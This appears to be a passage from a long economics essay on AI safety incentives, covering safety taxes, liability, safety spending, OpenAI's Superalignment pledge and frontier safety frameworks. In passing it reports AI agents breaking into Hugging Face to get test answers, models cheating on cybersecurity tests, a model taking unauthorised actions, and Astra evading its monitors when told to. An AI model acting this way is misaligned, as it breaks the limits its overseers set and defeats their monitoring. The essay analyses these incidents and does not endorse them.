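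In the example, the safeguard cuts the external loss from $900 million a year to $450 million. If the tax fell by the same amount, the company would save $500 million in all and buy the safeguard. If the government instead collected the $900 million as a charge on computing power, installing the safeguard would not reduce the bill, so the company would save only the original $50 million and decline. The company might use less computing power, which could make it safer, but the charge would also raise the cost of safety filters that use computing power, such as Anthropic's classifiers.

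Rewarding safeguards would require someone to assess them. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for developers whose systems do well on safety tests, but they warn that firms may learn to pass the tests without reducing the danger. They also consider a tax on unusually high profits, which would take money from the developers that gain most from powerful models but would not depend on how safe their models were.

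The right tax also depends on the odds of the disaster. If experts put the yearly chance anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the right tax ranges from $9 million to $900 million. The developer may know more about the odds than the government does. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), who found that a standard Pigouvian tax falls short because regulators cannot observe what developers believe about the danger. Guerreiro and colleagues propose separate rules for experimenting with a system and for releasing it.

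Even a badly calibrated tax could pay for inspectors and testing. Faivre and Cen note that tax offices already know how to collect money from companies, and that the US Congress can pass some tax bills with a simple majority. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, but it addresses the burden on the power grid, not the danger of what AI models can do.

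### When a charge becomes permission

Faivre and Cen also consider the objection that a company may treat the tax as a fee that entitles it to carry on. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that when day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. Many had presumably felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine let them pay for the extra time instead. An AI company that now maintains a costly filter because its managers think it right might likewise drop the filter once paying a tax seemed to be enough.

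A Pigouvian tax is meant to work as a price, however. If a developer pays the full outside cost of an activity and still makes a profit, the activity probably does more good than harm. The objection is strongest when the tax is too low or when money cannot make up for the harm. Faivre and Cen give discrimination and loss of privacy as possible examples of such harm, because taxing them would imply that some amount was acceptable at the right price.

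### What happened at Character.AI

Character.AI, which runs a platform for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It faced lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. These cases should be among the easier ones for liability to handle, because the victims used the product themselves, their families knew which company to sue, and the harm was much smaller than in the example's imaginary disaster.

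Character.AI owed more than $50 million, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. On November 4 the court approved rules for selling all or nearly all of the assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

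Lawsuits were one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy, but perhaps not the main one. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". A company with the same lawsuits but more revenue might have survived.

It is not yet known how much the families will recover, but the sale alone probably could not pay large claims in full. If the debts were exactly $50 million and all creditors ranked equally, the $32 million from the sale would pay 64 cents on the dollar. Another $100 million in claims from families would reduce that to about 21 cents. The real figure could be lower because secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are usually paid first. It could be higher if the company has other money or if an insurer or another defendant contributes.

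The bankruptcy also weakens the idea that a valuable start-up can raise money when it needs to compensate victims. Futurism reported in October 2026 that investors had once valued Character.AI at a billion dollars. That valuation depended on expected growth, and most of the value was gone by the time the company had to pay its creditors.

Liability may have changed how Character.AI treated younger users. In October 2025, while families were suing it over deaths, the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. Regulators and the press were also pressing it to change, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause.

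Bankruptcy courts usually let a buyer take a company's assets free of old claims. The new owner could then earn money from the platform without paying for harm from before the sale, though it would be liable for new harm. The old shareholders lose their investment. That should worry investors in similar companies, but only up to the amount they put in.

### Harms that no price reaches

Some harms have too many causes for anyone to work out who should pay how much. Trout gives the example of the slow decline of American newsrooms, where online advertising, social media and changing business models all contributed. He expects similar trouble if AI agents from several companies interact and cause damage that none would have caused alone. The government could tax all the companies without tracing the harm, but it would still have to guess how much harm each unit of activity added.

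Other harms would be too large for any available source of money to cover. Trout puts the combined surplus capital of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which also has to support their policies on homes, cars and businesses. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If another pandemic cost as much and insurers used all their surplus capital to pay for it, victims would still bear 93% of the loss.

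Some victims would have nobody to sue. The developer of an open model might have closed years before someone misused the model, and the attacker might be a foreign government that ignores American courts. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Trout accepts that no commercial insurer can cover human extinction, but he argues that preventing smaller AI disasters should also make extinction less likely if the two have similar causes. He has also suggested that the government charge developers premiums for disasters too large to insure, which would amount to a Pigouvian tax.

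The government would need to estimate the probability of harm to set those premiums. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts it above 50%. A premium based on Hinton's estimate would be more than ten times as high as one based on the survey's median.

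## What AI companies spend and what they have given up for safety

AI developers have said what resources some of their safeguards use, usually as a percentage of computing power. These figures are hard to add up into a safety budget because each is a percentage of something different.

### What the companies have disclosed

In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that the system adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, and that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra computing. If that work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add 2% to the company's total.

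OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. During the pause, its staff attacked the company's own research systems to find weaknesses. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in August the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

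Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of what its misuse filters might cost in dollars. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion. Suppose that answering customers' requests cost half the revenue. If filters made up 1% to 5% of that cost, the range of Anthropic's recent figures for different models, they would cost between $84 million and $420 million a quarter. The higher amount is more than a fifth of the profit.

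Anthropic could pay either amount. In mid-2025, Trout thought it probably lacked the cash to cover a $20 billion liability, but by Mowshowitz's account it now has $131 billion on hand. It has other uses for that money, since it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

Anthropic's founders will have unusual freedom to keep a safeguard that other shareholders dislike. According to its prospectus, a company the founders own will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust is meant for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, so outsiders' protection would depend largely on what the founders want.

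Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic used the prospectus to downplay its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to downplay such sacrifices when selling shares and to stress them to regulators or recruits.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how people could control an AI system smarter than all of them combined. It promised this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI had never come close to providing that much, according to six people familiar with the team.

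The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20 over four years, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If OpenAI's total later grew to 1,000 units, 5 would be 0.5% of it. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

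OpenAI reset computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Kahn's sources said executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. One source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. Five others said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and the team no longer had anyone with enough influence to argue for its share. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

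In April 2026 the *New Yorker* put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that was a yearly share of the total on which the pledge was based, the team received between a fifth and two fifths of what it would have received in equal yearly amounts. If it was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had at the time, the team may have received somewhat more, because the total was growing.

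The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still deliver most of the computing power, though not to the team it intended. The 20% that it disclosed in August 2026 does not fulfil the pledge, because that figure is the extra cost of monitoring current work and the pledge was for research into controlling much more capable systems.

The refusals fit the prediction that a firm puts its private return first. The Superalignment team had no customers, its published results would have helped rivals, and the disaster it hoped to prevent might have been years away. Products that needed the same chips were already earning money. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

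But the executives may also have doubted the research, and a manager who expects a project to fail has a reason to refuse it chips even if he cares about the people it is meant to protect. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn read as a shift away from theoretical work on future models. Altman later said that his instincts did not fit much of the traditional work on AI safety, according to Tech Brew's account of the *New Yorker* article.

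### Why the totals are disputed

The published percentages look comparable until one asks what each is a percentage of:

| Measure | Reported size | Percentage of what | Who stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misuse filters | About 1% to 5%, depending on the model | Computing used to answer customers | Mostly strangers |
| OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 | About 20% | Computing used by the work it covers | Strangers and OpenAI itself |
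| OpenAI's pledge in 2023 | 20% over four years | Computing secured by July 2023 | Everyone, if the research succeeded |
| What Superalignment reportedly received | 1% to 2% | Unclear | Everyone, if the research succeeded |

Staff numbers can mislead in a similar way. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that, after disbanding its Superalignment team, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. A count of safety team members would have fallen by 25, even if some of them carried on with the same work. Holmes saw a case for the change but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

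Departures are easier to count. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman. The list does not show how many people the company hired or moved into similar jobs.

Much safety work also serves a commercial purpose. Training an AI agent not to cheat makes it safer and gives customers a better product. Guarding a model's weights protects a trade secret and keeps the model away from thieves who might misuse it. Research into how a model reaches its answers could expose hidden dangers or help the company build a stronger model.

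Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 25 study the control of future systems, 75 work on preventing misuse and 200 make the products more reliable. The laboratory could truthfully report that 2.5%, 10% or 30% of its researchers work on safety, depending on what it counts as safety. A critic would probably cite 2.5%, and the company 30%. An outsider would need the headcount for each kind of work to judge whether the laboratory underinvests in protecting third parties.

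### What Jones thinks a society should spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones approached the question from the other end, by asking how much spending on AI's existential risk would be worthwhile. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical American who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. This person cares only about their own life. The best choice satisfies:

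s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here, s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the chance of extinction. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules, and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so V is about 180. With a 1% risk and a cautious η of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the person should spend nearly 1.8% of their income.

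For his main estimate, Jones assumes that money could remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed from the main estimate | Best spending, as a share of yearly GDP |
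|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| The person also values future people, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations in which he drew the main assumptions at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If the risk in the main estimate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the best budget would be zero.

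Jones's weakest assumption is about how much protection money buys, because he has no measurements of it. In his model, the first dollar buys the most protection and each later one buys slightly less. In practice, a shortage of people who know how to do the research could limit what spending achieves. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the coronavirus pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, but he does not claim that this was the right amount.

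One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount of safety spending is "way bigger than anything we’re spending now" (Gilson 2026). He gives no estimate of current spending, so the size of the gap is unknown.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, an average of $1.4 trillion a year. Jones's 1% would equal about 22% of that annual average. His main estimate of 15.8% would be about $4.9 trillion a year, or about 3.5 times the average.

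These amounts are what a whole society should spend, and a government could pay much of this. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research. But his formula implies that companies left to themselves would spend too little. Under his main assumptions, a decision-maker who paid the full cost would spend nothing if it counted less than about 24% of the value of the lives at stake. A company that counted only the lives of its owners and staff would fall far below that threshold.

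### Whether customers come first

If firms based their safety spending closely on their own return, they would protect their customers and revenue first, and strangers later or not at all. The record of AI companies only partly fits this pattern.

Companies have added safeguards that do little for the person using the product. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra protections, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sealed-off environments for models during research and close monitoring of models that staff use inside the company, neither of which improves the answers customers receive.

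These safeguards may still make financial sense. In the earlier example, the $200 million safeguard paid for itself only if the company had at least $40 billion to lose. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations of several trillion dollars. A company worth $1 trillion would buy the safeguard if it expected the disaster to destroy 4% of its value. So we cannot tell whether rich developers pay for filters against biological weapons to protect the victims or the shareholders.

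Harm to individual strangers is a better test of the theory, because it seldom threatens the company's value. For example, people have used Grok to make fake intimate images of others. If Virginia's attorney general is right that safeguards were missing, Musk's companies neglected the people the theory predicts they would, though the allegation concerns only one group of companies.

OpenAI has worked on protecting its users and protecting other people at the same time. When it announced the training pause in August 2026, it also had a new version of its chatbot for teenagers, which Fortune described as avoiding sex and suicide and helping with homework. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of announcements, includes more protections for teenagers in October and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads in November. The teenagers are OpenAI's own users, while stopping a runaway workload could protect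 anyone it might reach. The order of the announcements is little evidence of how OpenAI ranked this work in its funding, since a cheap feature and an expensive one each get one announcement.

### A fault that customers would notice

Cheating by AI agents should be among the first faults a firm fixes. An agent that games a test or breaks rules to make a task look finished gives the customer bad work, and the customer can switch to a rival.

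Britain's AI Security Institute studied the same fault in cybersecurity tests. It counted an attempt as cheating when a model, without being told to cheat, went outside the permitted scope or took a prohibited action. A second AI system reviewed the records and could miss cases, so the results are minimum estimates. The Decoder reported that every leading model in the study tried to cheat. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol produced text noting that an action might be prohibited and then took the action anyway.

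Cheating of this kind can also hurt strangers. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, so training agents to respect the limits of a task would have protected a company that was not the customer. A firm has more reason to pay for such training than for a filter that protects only strangers, because the training also benefits customers. AISI warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often.

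### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, instead of selling it to everyone, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

The lost revenue depends on how many more customers an open release would have attracted, which outsiders can't observe. Mowshowitz's figures imply that Anthropic had revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $7.7 billion in two months. If an open release would have raised revenue by 5%, waiting two months cost about $390 million.

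Anthropic had self-interested reasons to accept such a loss. If criminals had used the model, the company could have faced lawsuits, new regulation and a damaged reputation just before it sold shares. Announcing that the model was too dangerous to sell also advertised how capable it was, and the selected organisations could become large customers. If Anthropic was short of computing power, the restriction cost less than it appears, because the company could use the same chips to serve customers of its other models.

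The restriction also gave defenders time to fix software that millions of people use without paying Anthropic. If the model was as good at hacking as Anthropic said, those people received much of the benefit, whatever the company's motives.

The sacrifice also lasted only about two months. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. If no rival could sell an equally capable model in those two months, Anthropic risked losing few customers by waiting. Holding the model back after a competitor had released an equally capable one would have been stronger evidence of concern for outsiders, because Anthropic would have lost sales and could not have kept the ability from criminals for long. But the restriction would then have protected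 fewer people.

### Waymo's freeway rides

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a closed construction area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

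Waymo had no choice in California, so only its pause in other states could be evidence of its own priorities. Even there, it had reason to fear that regulators would copy California, and a serious freeway crash during those weeks would have looked much worse than one before the order. Waymo also kept most of its business, since its cars still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

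A crash would also be easy to trace, unlike harm from a misused chatbot. The harm is immediate, the car carries Waymo's name, and its sensors record the crash. The passengers are Waymo's customers, and they share the danger with the construction workers and other drivers. For these reasons, much of the possible loss would fall on Waymo, and a company that cared only about its private return might well have paused the rides too.

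Waymo's pause in freeway rides may not have made strangers safer. Waymo says its cars crash far less often than human drivers do. If that is true, any passengers who switched to ordinary cars may have added to the risk on the road. But the comparison comes from the company, and it doesn't show how its cars compare with human drivers at a closed construction site on a freeway. Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by November 30, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

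### The requests that companies refused

Anthropic announced that it was restricting Mythos, and people could see that Waymo's cars had left the freeways, but companies usually reject safeguards in private. If a company's staff propose ten safeguards that would reduce revenue and managers approve only three, the public may hear about those three and none of the rejections. The company would then look the same as one whose staff proposed three safeguards and whose managers approved them all.

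The public learned about Superalignment's rejected requests because people spoke to Kahn anonymously. Some feared losing their jobs, and others feared losing their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

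Leaks are biased towards refusals, because researchers who were denied chips have more reason to talk to a reporter than those who got them. Managers may also have had good reasons to refuse, such as another safety project that would make better use of the same chips. A leaked refusal shows that someone wanted a safeguard, but not what it would have cost or how much harm it would have prevented.

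Chakravorti argues that AI companies should publish a prospectus for the public as well as the one they write for investors. The public version could list the safeguards a company considered and rejected, with their estimated cost and the people they would have protected. The company's lawyers would probably object, because a victim could use the list in court to show that the company knew of a precaution and decided against it.

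## Whether voluntary frontier safety frameworks change the calculation

Companies usually turn down safeguards in private. But in a frontier safety framework, a developer publicly promises to add specific safeguards if its tests find a dangerous capability. It makes this promise before it knows what the safeguards will cost. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and note that most work of this kind was still voluntary.

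### A trigger instead of a return

Under a framework, a firm decides whether to add a safeguard based on what the model can do rather than on the loss the firm expects to bear. In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, the company declined to spend $200 million a year on a safeguard that would save it only $50 million. If it had promised that safeguard for any model capable of causing such a disaster, it would have to add the safeguard whenever tests showed that capability, despite the $150 million shortfall.

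OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has the plainest conditions for withholding a model or halting its development. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with two levels of danger for each, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards even while it is developing the model, and until it has specified them, it must "halt further development".

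Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a firm commitment on one existing danger. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will "maintain or improve on" its current protections, including its classifiers, regardless of what rivals do. For more advanced capabilities, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not cause a catastrophe, but writes that it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

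Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. In April 2026 the company added a lower set of levels to track. It assesses the model as a whole and makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). A judgement about acceptable risk leaves more room for commercial reasons than an instruction to halt does.

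Many frameworks set no conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists eight companies whose policies include such conditions and twelve whose policies explain how the company may update the policy.

### Where rivals and costs come back in

OpenAI may weaken a safeguard if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain "more protective" than the other developer's. That last condition is easy to meet if the other developer has no safeguards, since even a poor filter is more protective than none. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI decides for itself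 whether it is met.

The clause relies on *marginal risk*, the harm a model adds to what people could already do with other models. Low marginal risk can be a sound reason to drop a safeguard. Suppose attackers can easily switch to an unprotected rival, so the $200 million safeguard prevents only $50 million of expected harm instead of $500 million. It would then cost more than it saved everyone combined. But if five developers all reason this way, none will install the safeguard, even though it would cost $1 billion a year and prevent $2.5 billion of harm if all five did.

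Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it helps bring about a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The company's commitments about competitors cover three situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
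- If every competitor with a highly capable model has strong protections, Anthropic will match or exceed them for its own highly capable models, and will delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. This applies to models at any level.

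None of these covers the case of a careless rival close behind. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it does not promise to. Its commitment is therefore firmest when it has a clear lead and a delay would set it back relatively little, because nobody is about to overtake it. A delay would set it back most with a careless rival close behind, which is also when the race models predict great danger.

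### Who decides that a model is dangerous

In both companies, executives make the ordinary decisions:

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to go ahead | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, after advice from an internal safety group |
| Who else has a say | The board and Anthropic's trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
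| Changing the framework | The board, on a proposal from the two executives and after consulting the trust | The same executives who decide on releases, after advice from the safety group |

OpenAI's executives also appoint the safety group's members to one-year terms. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concludes that Google DeepMind likewise relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

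Firms have to use judgement because it isn't obvious when a model crosses one of these thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for such models, so in this case the uncertainty led to more caution.

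In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. Anthropic will not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress have slowed. It reasons that the danger lies in progress that keeps accelerating. This technical argument also affects the company's obligations, because both commitments that can require a delay apply only to highly capable models, which this threshold defines.

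A company also needs staff to test its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still had a team dedicated to this. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the framework's hardest test. OpenAI said the team still existed.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

In its first policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version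 that separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

In its current policy, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the unconditional promise before having to act on it.

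A company pursuing its private return would withdraw a promise that looked likely to become expensive, but so might a company that cared only about the public, if it believed that its absence from the frontier would make the world less safe. Anthropic's revision is consistent with either motive. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that Anthropic could have made the original commitment conditional on what rivals did, so the change was massive. This objection holds even if the new policy is wiser, because people who relied on the old promise had no reason to expect an exception.

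Smaller revisions before and after the rewrite loosened some parts of the policy and tightened others. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. The last round of evaluations had been three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they could have missed a dangerous one, although Anthropic judged the risk to be low. In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first released a model under its stricter safety standard, it changed the standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. In April 2026, two months after the rewrite, Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review, and in July it required itself to disclose each redaction in its public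 risk reports.

Anthropic disclosed its 2024 compliance lapses itself. But it had little to lose by admitting them, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would behave if compliance meant falling behind other frontier developers.

### The test at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a more expensive test in August 2026. Its own announcements show how the Critical threshold worked in practice:

| Date | What OpenAI announced |
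|---|---|
| August 7 | It could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it was pausing work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| August 18 | It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold |
| September 1 | Astra had reached the Critical level, the large run had restarted on August 28, and the safeguards were good enough for release |
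| September 3 | It was releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On August 18, many research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

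The framework's contribution is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) ties the measures of August 7 directly to the threshold. But the two-week pause in training also followed OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and the company cited both the threshold and the breach as reasons for its new caution. The embarrassment of the breach could have led to much the same pause without any framework.

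OpenAI also did less than "halt further development" suggests, because it let work on Astra continue where the new controls were in place. It could reply that the framework required a halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can't easily check whether it had done so, since the framework lists detailed security practices for the High level but none for the Critical level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Eleven days after its first warning about Astra, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

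The new safeguards protected outsiders in tests. In an experiment based on the Hugging Face breach, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the older model.

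OpenAI accepted a continuing cost when it released Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI monitors all customer use in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost". The monitoring also burdens customers by sometimes interrupting legitimate work. However, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI had to decide whether the remaining risk was small enough while also wanting to sell the model, and it released Astra 27 days after its first warning.

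### Pauses that no threshold required

Anthropic also paused, although its framework did not require it. Axios reports that in mid-August the company said a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

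Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. If each engineer cost $1 million a year, the move would cost $150 million a year, plus the value of the products they would have built. Better security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, so outsiders get only part of the benefit. Still, the pause and the transfers show that a company can do more than its framework requires. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best.

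On September 30, 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google risked losing customers to a strong competitor, because OpenAI had put Astra on sale almost four weeks earlier. Anthropic may not have faced that risk when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the company's framework to the model and describes an access programme for trusted users. Google may also have had commercial reasons to wait, such as a shortage of computing power.

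### Can a promise escape private return?

Companies write their own frameworks, so a sceptic would expect them to promise only what is already profitable. The best reply is that a company's mission and governance can let it make promises that ordinary shareholders would reject. At Anthropic, for example, a trust whose members have no financial stake must approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk. But the trust has only a consulting role when the board changes the framework, and executives make most decisions without needing its approval, so this structure does not guarantee that the company will make such promises.

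The sceptic also expects a company to break or rewrite a promise once it becomes expensive. Employees can make breaking it costly too. More than 1,100 people at leading AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026, which asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Anthropic must give at least 200 employees each risk report without redactions, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company has promised not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns. In the example, breaking the promise saves the company $150 million a year, so it would keep the promise if breaking it drove away researchers worth more than that.

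Staff pressure has failed before. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after the team's leaders resigned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, told Mills that companies still invite him to speak and that their employees keep asking themselves whether they should stop. An employee who holds shares may lose money if the company slows down, which makes resigning or objecting harder.

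Another premise is that outsiders cannot see whether a company keeps its promises, so breaking one does it little harm. A published framework gives reporters and rivals something to check, and Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as apparently competing to seem more attentive to safety as they prepared to sell shares. This competition rewards visible actions, such as announcing a two-week pause, but hardly anyone would notice if a company skipped a difficult test. Investors who dislike a scandal also expect better models, and Mills reports that the pressure to deliver them grows with the companies' valuations.

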